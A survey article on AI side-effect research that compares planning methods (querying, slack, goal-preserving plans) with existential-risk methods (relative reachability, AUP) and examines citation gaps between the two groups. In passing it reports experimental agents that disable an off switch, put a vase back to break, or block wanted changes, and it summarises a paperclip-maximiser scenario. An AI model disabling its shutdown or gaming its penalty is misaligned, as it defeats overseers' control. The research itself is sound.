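# Citation between planning research and existential-risk research on AI side effects

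## The side-effect problem and the two groups that studied it

In artificial intelligence research, a side effect is a change an agent makes to its environment that is not part of its stated objective. An agent is any program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as the software steering a household robot. In the usual example, a robot must get from point A to point B as quickly as possible, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The robot drives straight through and breaks the vase. It is behaving as specified, because the designer rewarded speed and left vases out of the objective.

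From about 2016, two groups of researchers looked for general ways to prevent such damage. One came from automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions to reach a goal, and from the neighbouring field of multi-agent systems. The other came from existential-risk research, which deals with the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe from which humanity does not recover. Both groups used the vase example and often the same mathematics, but people who know the area often say that the two rarely cited each other.

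### Why silence about the vase means indifference

Most papers in both groups describe the robot's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function, which assigns a number to every action in every state. It usually also includes a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent's algorithm searches for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total of discounted reward.

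Suppose that reaching B gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0, that the straight path takes four steps and the detour around the vase six, and that γ is 0.99. A reward of 1 received after n steps is worth γⁿ, so the straight path scores 0.99⁴, about 0.961, and the detour 0.99⁶, about 0.941. Because the objective leaves out the vase, it gives the vase no value. Two worlds that differ only in whether the vase is whole score the same, so a gain of 0.02 is enough to make the straight path preferable.

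A designer who thinks of the vase beforehand can subtract 0.05 for breaking it, so that the detour scores higher. But a room also contains electrical sockets, walls and many other things. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues doubted that anyone could identify and penalize every possible disruption. They wrote that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment".

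A blanket ban on irreversible changes does not work either. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) compare the vase example with an agent whose task is to make an omelette. The agent has to break eggs to do this, which is as irreversible as breaking a vase. A general method has to let the agent break the eggs but keep it from breaking the vase, without a designer specifying each case.

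Factored MDPs, which matter for the planning papers, describe each state of the robot's world by separate features: the robot's location, whether the vase is whole, whether the carpet is clean, and whether the door is open. With 36 locations and three yes-or-no features there are 288 states, but a designer can talk about the features one at a time, and a side effect is a feature that changed without anyone requesting it. Zhang, Durfee and Singh studied a robot of this kind in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2018). It had to turn off a switch in a building full of doors, carpets and boxes. Their agent has a complete model of the building, and the only thing it doesn't know is which features its user minds it changing.

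STRIPS is a planning language in which a state is a set of true facts. Each action has preconditions and lists of the facts it adds and deletes. At the start, "robot at A" and "vase intact" are true. Going straight to B adds "robot at B" and deletes both of the others. The goal contains only "robot at B", so this plan solves the problem even though it breaks the vase. STRIPS has no reward function here, but its goal can omit the vase just as a reward function can.

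*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, defined a side effect in STRIPS as any change to the state that the goal did not explicitly prescribe. This definition includes the robot's departure from A, which nobody minds. The narrower term negative side effect (NSE) covers only side effects that the people affected would object to. Klassen and colleagues also suggested that planning researchers had overlooked incomplete objectives because they usually design a planning domain by hand for one task, often without the symbols needed to represent a side effect. For example, a domain with no facts about the vase cannot represent a change to it.

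Amodei and colleagues connected the side-effect problem with the frame problem, and Krakovna and colleagues and others on the existential-risk side later did the same. The frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, is that a logical description of an action has to state everything the action leaves unchanged, as well as what it changes. STRIPS deals with this by assuming that facts an action does not list stay the same. An objective has no such default, so the agent is free to change anything the designer leaves out of it.

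### The common starting point

Amodei and colleagues worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wanted problems that machine-learning researchers could start experimenting on immediately, and they thought discussion of superintelligent agents tended to become speculative. Google made the same argument in *Bringing Precision to AI Safety* (2016), its announcement of the paper. The paper listed five problems, starting with negative side effects. The others were reward hacking (an agent scoring well in a way its designer did not intend), oversight that takes too many resources to provide often, safe exploration during learning, and behaviour in conditions unlike those of training.

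They gave two reasons for addressing side effects in general rather than task by task. First, side effects are similar across tasks. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. Second, side effects are likely to be bad on average, because people have arranged their surroundings to suit themselves and a disruption tends to undo that.

The proposals were preliminary, and the authors found faults in most of them. One was to penalize the agent for changing its environment, using what later papers call an impact measure. The difficulty is choosing a baseline to compare the agent's changes with. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent will resist every change, including natural ones and those people make. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing, "doing nothing" has to be defined, and stopping suddenly may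 not be passive for a robot carrying a heavy box. The result also depends on how the state is represented. For example, a spinning fan can count as either constant or constantly changing.

One could learn the penalty over many tasks, instead of defining it by hand, and transfer it from one robot to another. Or one could penalize the agent's influence, so that a cleaning robot does not bring a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it has no plan to spill it. Amodei and colleagues considered measuring influence by empowerment, an existing measure of how much information an agent's actions can carry into its future state. They showed that this measure fails in simple cases. A button that cuts the power to a million houses counts as only one bit, and an agent penalized for empowerment might destroy a vase now to remove the option of breaking it later.

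The remaining ideas start from people's interests. On this view, side effects are a stand-in for negative externalities, the harms that one party's actions impose on others, and if everyone likes a side effect there is no reason to avoid it. An agent could therefore try to model what the people around it want. It could also remain uncertain about its own reward function, with a prior belief that random changes are more often harmful than helpful. For a first experiment, the group proposed a toy world with a block to move and scattered vases, all rearranged every episode. The agent gets no explicit instruction to avoid breaking the vases.

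Both groups' interest in side effects predates 2016. Amodei and colleagues credited an informal discussion of "low impact agents" to Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who had published a call for help with the mathematics in 2012. They also listed as related work a proposal, then more than twenty years old, to formalize Asimov's first law of robotics, chiefly within classical planning. Their 2016 paper gave the two groups a shared statement of the problem. Zhang and colleagues said that it had inspired the building in their robot example. Klassen and colleagues opened with its vase example and treated their simplest method as a planning version of the penalty on distance from the starting state. On the existential-risk side, Leike and colleagues, in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), restated the vase example and built a small test environment in which a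 careless agent pushes a box irretrievably into a corner.

### The main papers

The planning strand consists of the side-effect papers by researchers in automated planning and multi-agent systems:

- 2018: Zhang and colleagues, on querying the user about features (University of Michigan)
- 2020: Zhang, Durfee and Singh, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints in Markov Decision Processes* (University of Michigan)
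- 2020: Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (University of Massachusetts Amherst; Microsoft Research)
- 2020: Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, an overview (same institutions)
- 2021: Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others* (University of Toronto)
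- 2022: Klassen and colleagues, on STRIPS (University of Toronto; Queen's University)
- 2022: Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, a journal article by the 2020 team

The existential-risk strand consists of the side-effect papers and posts by researchers whose concern is catastrophic risk from advanced AI:

- 2017: Armstrong and Levinstein, *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, a manuscript dated 2015 and posted in May 2017 (Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford; Machine Intelligence Research Institute)
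- 2017: Leike and colleagues, on test environments (DeepMind)
- 2018: Krakovna and colleagues, on relative reachability, first posted in June 2018 and later revised (DeepMind)
- 2019: Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (University of California, Berkeley)
- 2019: Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, *Conservative Agency* (Oregon State University; University of California, Berkeley)
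- 2020: Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Oregon State University)
- 2020: Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (DeepMind)
- 2022: *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner's dissertation (Oregon State University)

Turner's second paper used tasks from a larger test environment, Wainwright and Eckersley's *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). Planning researchers have continued to study side effects, for example in Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues' *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (2024).

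### The claim about citations

The claim that the two groups never cited each other is false, because several papers on each list cite papers on the other. The claim that they rarely did so is harder to judge. It raises three questions: whether it is true, and if so, whether both groups neglected the other's work or mainly one did, and whether either group lost ideas or results as a result.

Two groups may ignore each other's work without losing anything if their methods solve different problems. A citation gap in which only one group ignores the other needs a different explanation from one in which both do.

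Whether the two groups missed chances to cite each other depends on what counts as a missed chance. Armstrong and Levinstein could not have cited a Michigan paper that appeared a year after theirs, so a pair of papers counts only if it is available, meaning that the earlier paper was public in time for the later one to cite it. It also matters whether a citation is engaged. An engaged citation describes the earlier work and uses, compares or criticises it, rather than only including it in a list.

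### Sorting the papers

Counting citations between two strands means assigning each paper to one of them, which is partly a matter of judgement. Satinder Singh's group at Michigan is an example. Singh published *Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2017) with Zhang and Durfee at a planning conference, and in the same year co-wrote a paper on inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent infers a reward function from behaviour. The group's 2018 side-effect paper presents a planning algorithm, but its acknowledgements include money from the Open Philanthropy Project to the Center for Human-Compatible AI. That centre, at Berkeley, does AI safety research and also supported Turner and colleagues.

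Sheila McIlraith's group at Toronto has used techniques from both strands of research. The group's 2022 paper uses classical planning and was written to introduce the side-effect problem to the planning community. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, from the same group, ran their experiments with reinforcement-learning agents, which learn from reward by trial and error, as most agents in the existential-risk strand do.

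A paper's stated motivation often helps show which group it belongs to, but not always. Armstrong and Levinstein say they fear a very powerful AI that takes "make paperclips" as an instruction to seize the Earth's resources. Saisubramanian and colleagues argue in their overview that designers generally test for catastrophic failures before deployment, and that lesser harms deserve equal attention, such as a self-driving car splashing pedestrians because nobody told it to slow down for puddles. Many papers lie between these. Shah and colleagues write about vases, toy trains and apples, and don't mention catastrophe. Klassen and colleagues, who are planning researchers, do mention it, and repeat Stuart Russell's example of a robot that is sent for coffee and kills everyone in its way.

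Papers are sorted by the first author's research group, and by the paper's stated motivation where the group leaves room for doubt. Venue, funding and technique do not count. The Michigan, Massachusetts and Toronto papers therefore belong to the planning strand, including the Toronto work on reinforcement learning. The DeepMind and Berkeley papers belong to the existential-risk strand, more because of their groups' work on AI safety than because of anything in their introductions. Turner's papers have to be sorted by motivation, since Oregon State is not a centre of either movement. They go in the existential-risk strand because Turner and colleagues describe harms ranging from broken equipment to future AI systems "which negatively transform the world", and Turner later reused that study in a dissertation on power-seeking AI. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is in neither strand, because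 nearly everyone cites it and counting it would make the strands look closer than they were.

The result depends most on how the Michigan group is classified. Its 2018 paper is the earliest in the planning strand, so existential-risk authors had longer to cite it than any other planning paper. Someone who sorted by funder could move the group to the existential-risk side, and citations of its paper by Turner or Krakovna would then no longer count as contact between the two groups.

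## The methods compared on one example

Whether the two groups of researchers should have cited each other depends on whether they worked on the same problem. Both used the vase example, but methods that share an example can compute different things. Existential-risk researchers proposed relative reachability and attainable utility preservation. Planning researchers proposed minimax-regret querying, planning with slack, goal-preserving plans, and a reward for what other agents can still achieve.

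All six methods can handle a case in which a robot has to clear a tool off a table. Throwing the tool away costs 2, putting it on a high shelf that only the robot can reach costs 3, and putting it on a low shelf that a person can also reach costs 5. The objective covers only the table, so a robot that minimizes its costs throws the tool away. The high shelf comes from Klassen and colleagues, who remark that a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf can still use it later, but shorter agents may not be able to.

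### Measuring lost options

An impact measure needs a number for how much the agent has changed. Krakovna and colleagues subtract such a number from the reward at every step:

r(s, a) − β · d(s⁺; b)

Here s⁺ is the state after the action, b is the baseline state, d measures how far s⁺ deviates from b, and β is the weight of the penalty. Their choice for d, relative reachability, builds on how easily the agent can get from one state to another:

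R(x; y) = the maximum, over all policies, of the expected value of γᵣᴺ

N is the number of steps from x to y, and γᵣ is a discount factor. Without discounting, γᵣ is 1 and R is the probability that the agent ever gets to y if it follows the best policy for doing so. Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability over all states x, compared with the baseline:

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

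Suppose a state consists only of the tool's position: table, bin, high shelf or low shelf. While the tool is on the table, the robot can reach all four states. It cannot retrieve the tool from the bin, so discarding the tool rules out the other three states and has a penalty of 3/4. From either shelf the robot can still move the tool anywhere, so the penalty is 0. With β = 10 and no discounting, the total cost is 2 + 7.5 = 9.5 for discarding, 3 for the high shelf and 5 for the low shelf. The robot chooses the high shelf, as it would for any β above 4/3. No value of β makes it choose the low shelf, because the penalty depends only on the robot's own abilities.

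Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method of Turner and colleagues, looks at achievable rewards instead of reachable states. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which need not have anything to do with the task. Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest total discounted reward that the agent can expect under the i-th of these functions if it takes action a in state s. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The penalty is

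PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent maximizes R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s), where SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅). Dividing by SCALE keeps the result from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

In the tool example, this means giving the robot one auxiliary reward for each of the four positions, with a value of 1 that it can receive once. Without discounting, discarding the tool lowers three of the four values from 1 to 0. The penalty is 3 and the scale is 4, so the ratio is again 3/4 and the robot again chooses the high shelf. In this sense, relative reachability is a special case of AUP, as both groups of authors noted.

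The auxiliary rewards can also be random, which surprised Turner and colleagues. The tool example suggests why this works. A function that assigns a random number to each position has a one-in-four chance of giving the bin the highest number. In the other cases, throwing the tool away lowers the reward the robot could still obtain. With five random functions, the chance that all of them rank the bin first is 1 in 1,024. Turner and colleagues found that five were enough in a gridworld where the agent could push a crate into a corner.

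### Interference and offsetting

Nothing on the table changes unless the robot acts, so the tool's scores are the same whichever baseline the designer chooses. The choice matters a great deal when things also change without the robot, and Krakovna and colleagues built small gridworlds to show how.

In the Sushi gridworld, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt, and a hungry person eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and the trip takes the same number of steps whether or not the agent touches the dish. If the baseline is the starting state, eating the sushi counts as damage because it makes earlier states unreachable. The agent therefore takes the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, meaning that the agent prevents changes it did not cause, including ones that people want.

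In the Vase gridworld, a vase on a belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking it off. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have broken, so the inaction baseline counts the vase as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. The agent therefore collects its reward, then puts the vase back on the belt and lets it break, which is called offsetting.

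The stepwise inaction baseline avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step only. The agent is penalized once for taking the vase off the belt, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by putting it back. A comparison at a single moment would miss delayed effects, such as a vase breaking two steps after the agent puts it on a belt. Krakovna's and Turner's groups therefore both compare two simulated futures in which the agent does nothing further, one starting after the action and one starting from the baseline.

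A third gridworld, Box, is the DeepMind test from 2017 in which a careless agent pushes a box into a corner. A slightly longer path to the goal leaves the box where the agent can still move it. Relative reachability with discounting gave these results:

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Fails (interference) | Passes | Passes |
| Inaction | Passes | Fails (offsetting) | Passes |
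| Stepwise inaction | Passes | Passes | Passes |

A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline state, failed in Box with every baseline. Pushing the box in either direction makes the old state unreachable, so the agent receives the maximum penalty either way and takes the shorter path. For the same reason, this measure penalizes breaking one vase as much as breaking a hundred.

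Each result is an average over 20 runs of 10,000 episodes. For each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of its weight, β, between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that scored best on the designer's true standard, which the agent could not see. The designer of a real robot couldn't tune the weight this way, so the passes overstate how well the penalties would work in practice. The failures are more informative, because no weight they tried prevented them. An agent without any penalty scored 0.8 out of 1 in Sushi and 0.98 in Vase, so in those two gridworlds the penalty caused the bad behaviour.

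The stepwise baseline also has a weakness, which Krakovna and colleagues pointed out. If the agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car is no loss compared with a crash, so the agent is not penalized for it.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, with 30 random auxiliary rewards by default. The agent gained 1 for completing its task, and causing the side effect subtracted 2 from a score it could not see. In four of the gridworlds, the side effect was pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a pacing person, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to a person. In the fifth, Correction, it was disabling an off switch that would otherwise end the run after two steps. AUP passed all five. An ordinary learning agent failed with the crate, the pacing person and the switch, and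 relative reachability failed with the switch and the vase.

This comparison mainly tested design choices, because Turner and colleagues ran relative reachability with the inaction baseline and a penalty for losses only. AUP also failed with the vase when they gave it the inaction baseline, and it failed with the switch when they made it penalize only losses. A penalty for losses does not deter an agent from disabling its off switch, because the agent can achieve more by doing so than by being shut down. AUP normally penalizes gains as well. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used AUP's design choices. Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern with an off switch under the inaction baseline, and added that penalizing gains can also discourage an agent from making improvements that people want.

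### From gridworlds to SafeLife

Exact relative reachability requires computing the reachability between every pair of states, which is feasible only in small gridworlds. AUP requires one Q-function per auxiliary reward. In their later paper, Turner and colleagues applied AUP to SafeLife, whose levels have billions of possible states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours, and an agent can disturb a pattern just by coming near it.

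The agent earned its reward for making grey cells in marked places ("append" tasks) or removing red ones ("prune" tasks). The measure of side effects was how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent. This time there was a single auxiliary reward. A neural network learned to compress what the agent saw during 100,000 random steps into one number, and that number served as the reward. The penalty became a plain average of the changes in Q-values, without SCALE. Turner and colleagues compared the result with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, trained on the task reward alone:

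| Task | Side effects relative to PPO | Reward relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | 27.8% | Higher |
| prune-still-easy | About 75% | About the same |
| append-still | 63% | Lower |
| append-spawn | 39% | 111% |

An agent with a simple penalty on distance from the starting state caused fewer side effects than AUP in prune-still-easy and append-still, where the green cells change only if the agent disturbs them, but it earned less reward. In append-spawn, where new cells appear at random, this agent wandered about and usually earned nothing.

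The experiments are limited because Turner and colleagues evaluated the agents on the same levels used for training. They also could not explain why one auxiliary reward worked well while four or eight did worse, the opposite of what they had seen in gridworlds.

### Protecting other agents' options

Goal-preserving plans also count lost options, but the options may belong to someone else. Klassen and colleagues start from a list of pairs, each consisting of a goal G and an agent i that may want to achieve it later. Each pair has a weight w. The score of a plan π is

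score(π) = Σ w(G, i) · [agent i cannot achieve G after π]

where the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The list includes only goals that the agent could have achieved at the start, and each agent has to rely on its own actions. A plan is goal-preserving if no other plan for the same task has a lower score.

In the tool example, suppose the list contains "use the tool" twice, once for the robot and once for the person, each with a weight of 1. Discarding the tool blocks both goals and scores 2. Putting it on the high shelf blocks only the person's goal and scores 1. The low shelf scores 0, so the robot chooses it. The definition ignores the cost of actions, so the robot would choose the low shelf even if putting the tool there cost 500. Klassen and colleagues also define a simpler plan that changes as few facts as possible, but it doesn't favor any of the three options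 here, because each moves the tool from the table to one other place and so changes the same number of facts.

Despite the different vocabulary, the score is closely related to relative reachability. If the list contains only the robot's own goals, one for reaching each state, each with weight 1/|S|, then in a deterministic world the score is the fraction of all states that the robot could reach at the start but no longer can. This is relative reachability without discounting, with the starting state as baseline. For the tool it gives 3/4, 0 and 0, as before.

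To find such plans, Klassen and colleagues translate the problem into an ordinary planning problem with costs. The planner first achieves the robot's goal and saves a copy of the resulting state. It then tries to achieve each goal on the list using the relevant agent's actions, restoring the saved state after each attempt. It can also give up on a goal, which adds that goal's weight to the total cost. The lowest-cost plan therefore begins with the robot plan that blocks the least.

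Their main illustration is a wildlife domain. A robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches, which animals can't cross afterwards. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon a fountain. The truck can clean up to three squares. They also used nine problems adapted from standard planning benchmarks, plus two copies of one problem with extra irrelevant objects. Four of the problems show the range of results:

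| Problem | Goals blocked by a standard plan | Goals blocked when changing the fewest facts | Goals blocked by a goal-preserving plan | Planning time in seconds, standard and goal-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 and 38.0 |
| Floortile-a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 and 56.4 |
| Floortile-c | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 and 97.2 |
| Storage-c | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 and 16.2 |

In floortile-a, changing as little as possible blocked a goal that the standard plan had left open, so a smaller change isn't always less harmful. The evidence for goal-preserving plans is thin, because the standard plan blocked no goals in seven of the twelve problems. Two of the other five were copies, which left only three with anything to improve. The planning times are also not strictly comparable, because the goal-preserving problems needed a different planner.

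Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, applied the idea to reinforcement learning. Their agent acts first, and others use the same environment after it has finished. At every step it receives α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′), where r₁ is the reward for its own task. At the last step it also receives

γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

Each value function V gives the total reward a later agent can expect from the final state s′. The designer may not know who will come next or what they will want, so each V has a probability P(V). α₁ and α₂ are called caring coefficients.

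Suppose the robot and the person are equally likely to act next, and being able to use the tool is worth 1. The sum is then 0 for discarding, 1/2 for the high shelf and 1 for the low shelf. With α₁ = 1 and no discounting, the robot discards the tool if α₂ is below 2, puts it on the high shelf if α₂ is between 2 and 4, and puts it on the low shelf if α₂ is above 4. Under this reward, unlike under the goal-preserving score, the robot weighs other agents' interests against its own costs.

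Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also define a version that considers only the later agent who would be worst off. In that version the robot never uses the high shelf, because it is as useless to the person as the bin and takes more effort to use. Another version uses the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the initial state, so the agent avoids harming others but gets no reward for helping them.

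One of their kitchen experiments closely resembles the tool example. A tall agent has to put the salt away. When it considered only its own future, it could leave the salt on the top shelf, and the next, shorter agent needed an extra step. When it also considered the next agent, it avoided causing that extra step with no more effort of its own. In another scenario, the next cook has an allergy. The agent that considered only its own future cleaned the kitchen in one step, but the next agent was then unable to cook. The agent that considered the next cook took two steps to disinfect the kitchen.

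The comparison method in these tests was a simplified form of the future-tasks method that Krakovna's group published in 2020. It used the same formula as Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' method, but with the acting agent's own value functions, so the tests isolate the effect of whose future the agent considers. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also showed that without discounting, the simplest future-tasks reward is a special case of theirs.

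In a test modelled on Minecraft, two agents each had to build a box, one after the other, and both needed the only key to the factory. Raising α₂, which sets how much the first agent cares about the second, helped only up to a point. With α₂ = 0, the first agent left without returning the key, so the second could not build anything. A small positive α₂ made the first agent return the key with little or no loss of reward. At higher values, it also carried materials for the second agent, and the average reward of the two fell.

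### Asking people and learning from them

The remaining two methods get their information about side effects from people. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh divide the features of a factored MDP into three sets: free features, which the agent may change; locked features, which it must not change; and unknown features, which it treats as locked until the user says otherwise. A linear program finds the best policy that never visits a state in which a locked or unknown feature has changed.

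That policy may be expensive, so the agent can ask the user about at most k unknown features before it acts. It leaves out features that no optimal policy would change, whatever the user permits. Let u(q, c) be the value of the best policy open to the agent if it asks about the features in q and the user in fact permits changes to those in c. The maximum regret of a query q is

MR(q) = the maximum, over all q′ and c, of u(q′, c) − u(q, c)

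where q′ is any other query of the same size. The agent asks the query with the smallest maximum regret.

Suppose the robot already has permission to use the low shelf, which gives it a safe plan with a cost of 5, and it may ask about one other change. If it asks about discarding the tool, the worst case is that the user forbids this but would have allowed the high shelf. The robot then uses the plan with cost 5 when asking about the high shelf would have allowed one with cost 3, a regret of 2. If it asks about the high shelf, the worst case is that the user refuses but would have allowed discarding the tool. The plan's cost is then 5 instead of 2, a regret of 3. The robot therefore asks about discarding the tool, and uses the low shelf if the answer is no.

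The criterion ignores how likely each answer is. If hardly anyone lets a robot throw their tools away, a robot that uses its only question to ask about this has probably wasted it. Zhang and colleagues also ran experiments in which the user permits a change with some probability. Their algorithm still did better than the best known heuristic, which adds features to the query greedily, unless that probability was close to 0 or 1.

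Their main experiment took place on a 6 × 6 grid with ten carpets in random positions, over 1,500 trials. The robot had to reach a switch and earned more reward by walking on carpets than by walking around them, but it didn't know which carpets the user cared about. The algorithm found a query with minimal regret in every case they could check by brute force. Its advantage over the greedy heuristic was largest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant features. With very small or very large queries, the simpler methods did nearly as well. The regret figures measure how good the questions are, not how safe the robot is, since it never changes an unknown feature without permission.

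Planning with slack starts from a robot that does not even know which side effects are possible. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models*, give it two objectives in a fixed order. This is a lexicographic MDP, so called because the agent compares policies on the first objective before the second, as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter. The first objective is the task, with reward R₁, and the second is to minimize a penalty for negative side effects, R_N, which the agent has to learn. The slack δ loosens the order. The agent may choose any policy π that satisfies

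V₁(s₀; π) ≥ V₁,best(s₀) − δ

where V₁ is the expected task reward from the starting state s₀, and among these it picks the one with the lowest expected side-effect penalty.

Suppose the person objects strongly to discarding the tool, mildly to the high shelf and not at all to the low shelf. With no slack, the robot throws the tool away. The high shelf has a cost 1 above the minimum, so a slack of 1 permits it. The low shelf has a cost 3 above the minimum and needs a slack of 3. Saisubramanian and colleagues also give an algorithm for finding the smallest slack that avoids every side effect. It solves the task with all actions allowed, solves it again without the harmful ones, and subtracts the first cost from the second, here 5 − 2 = 3.

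The usual method for solving such problems is stricter than this definition. In the journal article by Saisubramanian and colleagues, the agent may take only actions whose expected task reward is within (1 − γ)δ of the best one in that state, because losing that much at every step would add up to δ. This limit is much too strict for a single decision, such as the one about the tool. With the γ of 0.95 from their experiments, a slack of 1 would allow a loss of only 0.05, and the robot would need a slack of 20 to use the high shelf.

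The experiments in the article used 15 × 15 grids. In one domain the agent pushed a box and could dirty a rug, and in the other it drove through puddles and could splash pedestrians. A mild side effect had a penalty of 5 and a severe one 10. The agent learned the penalties from people or by exploring, and a statistical model extended them to unseen states. Corrections, where a person stops the agent and names a better action, needed the fewest samples. With 500 samples, approval or disapproval of randomly chosen actions also reduced side effects considerably. Demonstrations worked less well, because the agent learned nothing about states that the demonstrator never visited.

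Saisubramanian and colleagues then varied the slack from 40% to 100% of the amount their algorithm had calculated. As the slack grew, the average side-effect penalty tended to fall, and the cost of the task rose only slightly. They also compared their method with a modified version of relative reachability. They had replaced its reachability formula with their own learned model of side effects, because its assumptions did not hold in their setting. The comparison therefore tested a weighted penalty against slack, using the same kind of learned information. The weighted penalty did poorly with the learned model. With a perfect model of side effects, it did much better and sometimes came close to an agent that knew all the penalties in advance.

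Later planning papers kept the ordered objectives. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) extended them to teams of robots that jointly cause side effects. *Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, 2025) let the order of the objectives depend on the context.

### Common ground and differences

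The six methods lead to different decisions about the same tool:

| Method | Assumptions | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | Weight 10 | High shelf |
| AUP | One auxiliary reward per position, weight 10 | High shelf |
| Goal-preserving plan | Robot and person may both want to use the tool | Low shelf |
| Reward for others' returns | Robot and person equally likely to be next, α₂ = 10 | Low shelf |
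| Minimax-regret query | One question, low shelf already permitted | Ask about discarding, then discard or use the low shelf |
| Slack | Person minds discarding most and the low shelf least | High shelf with slack 1, low shelf with slack 3 |

All the methods keep the incomplete objective, add something that limits the damage, and assume a model with a known set of states. The first four score lost options with closely related formulas, so a paper on one of them almost has to discuss the others. Slack partly overlaps with these four, because it is a rule for trading side effects against the task and works with any penalty, including relative reachability. A robot that minimized relative reachability with a slack of 1 would choose the high shelf, and its designer would not have to pick a weight. Querying differs most from the rest because it has no measure of impact, but it addresses the same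 problem.

Of the six methods, only querying and slack rely on human feedback. Two of the other four still need someone to decide whose interests count. If the designer leaves the person off the list of agents, the goal-preserving score gives both shelves a 0, so it doesn't favour the low one. Klassen and colleagues warned that a robot protecting the listed goals could disrupt unlisted ones.

The methods also differ in how much they depend on a vocabulary of features. Zhang's robot can ask only about changes that its features describe, and Klassen's planner can protect a goal only if it can express that goal in facts. When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the floor surface from the box-pushing agent's features, and puddles and pedestrians from the driving agent's, both agents became worse at avoiding side effects. Relative reachability and AUP don't need named features, but the agent's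 states must differ when something important differs. Neither method can penalize breaking a vase if whole and broken vases look the same to the agent.

The methods give different results for the shelves because they differ in whose abilities they protect. Relative reachability and AUP protect the agent's own abilities. This works as a substitute for protecting people's abilities as long as the agent and the people can do roughly the same things, as with a broken vase, which is lost to everyone. It fails for the high shelf, where their abilities differ, and a larger penalty weight does not fix it. Goal-preserving plans and the reward for others' returns handle this case if the designer knows what the other agents can do. Querying and slack do not directly protect anyone's abilities and instead rely on people to say what they mind.

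## What the reference lists show

The methods of the two strands overlap enough that most side-effect papers had a reason to discuss work from the other strand. Reference lists show how often they did. The sample has eight lists, seven from existential-risk papers that appeared between 2017 and 2021 and one from a 2020 planning paper.

Counting each reference list separately, the existential-risk papers cited 8 of the 15 planning papers they could have cited, compared with 22 of 25 earlier papers in their own strand. The gap comes almost entirely from the planning papers of 2020. Nearly every existential-risk paper that could have cited the first planning paper, from 2018, did.

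### Counting available pairs

The citation rate is the number of citations divided by the number of available pairs. A raw count of citations would mislead, because some authors had far more to cite than others. A pair is available if the earlier paper was public before the citing authors finished their final version. If four planning papers were public in time and the authors cited one, their rate is 1/4.

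Nobody cites everything, so a citation rate of 1/2 for the other strand means little without the same rate for the authors' own strand. The own-strand rate excludes papers that share an author with the citing paper, since researchers nearly always cite themselves.

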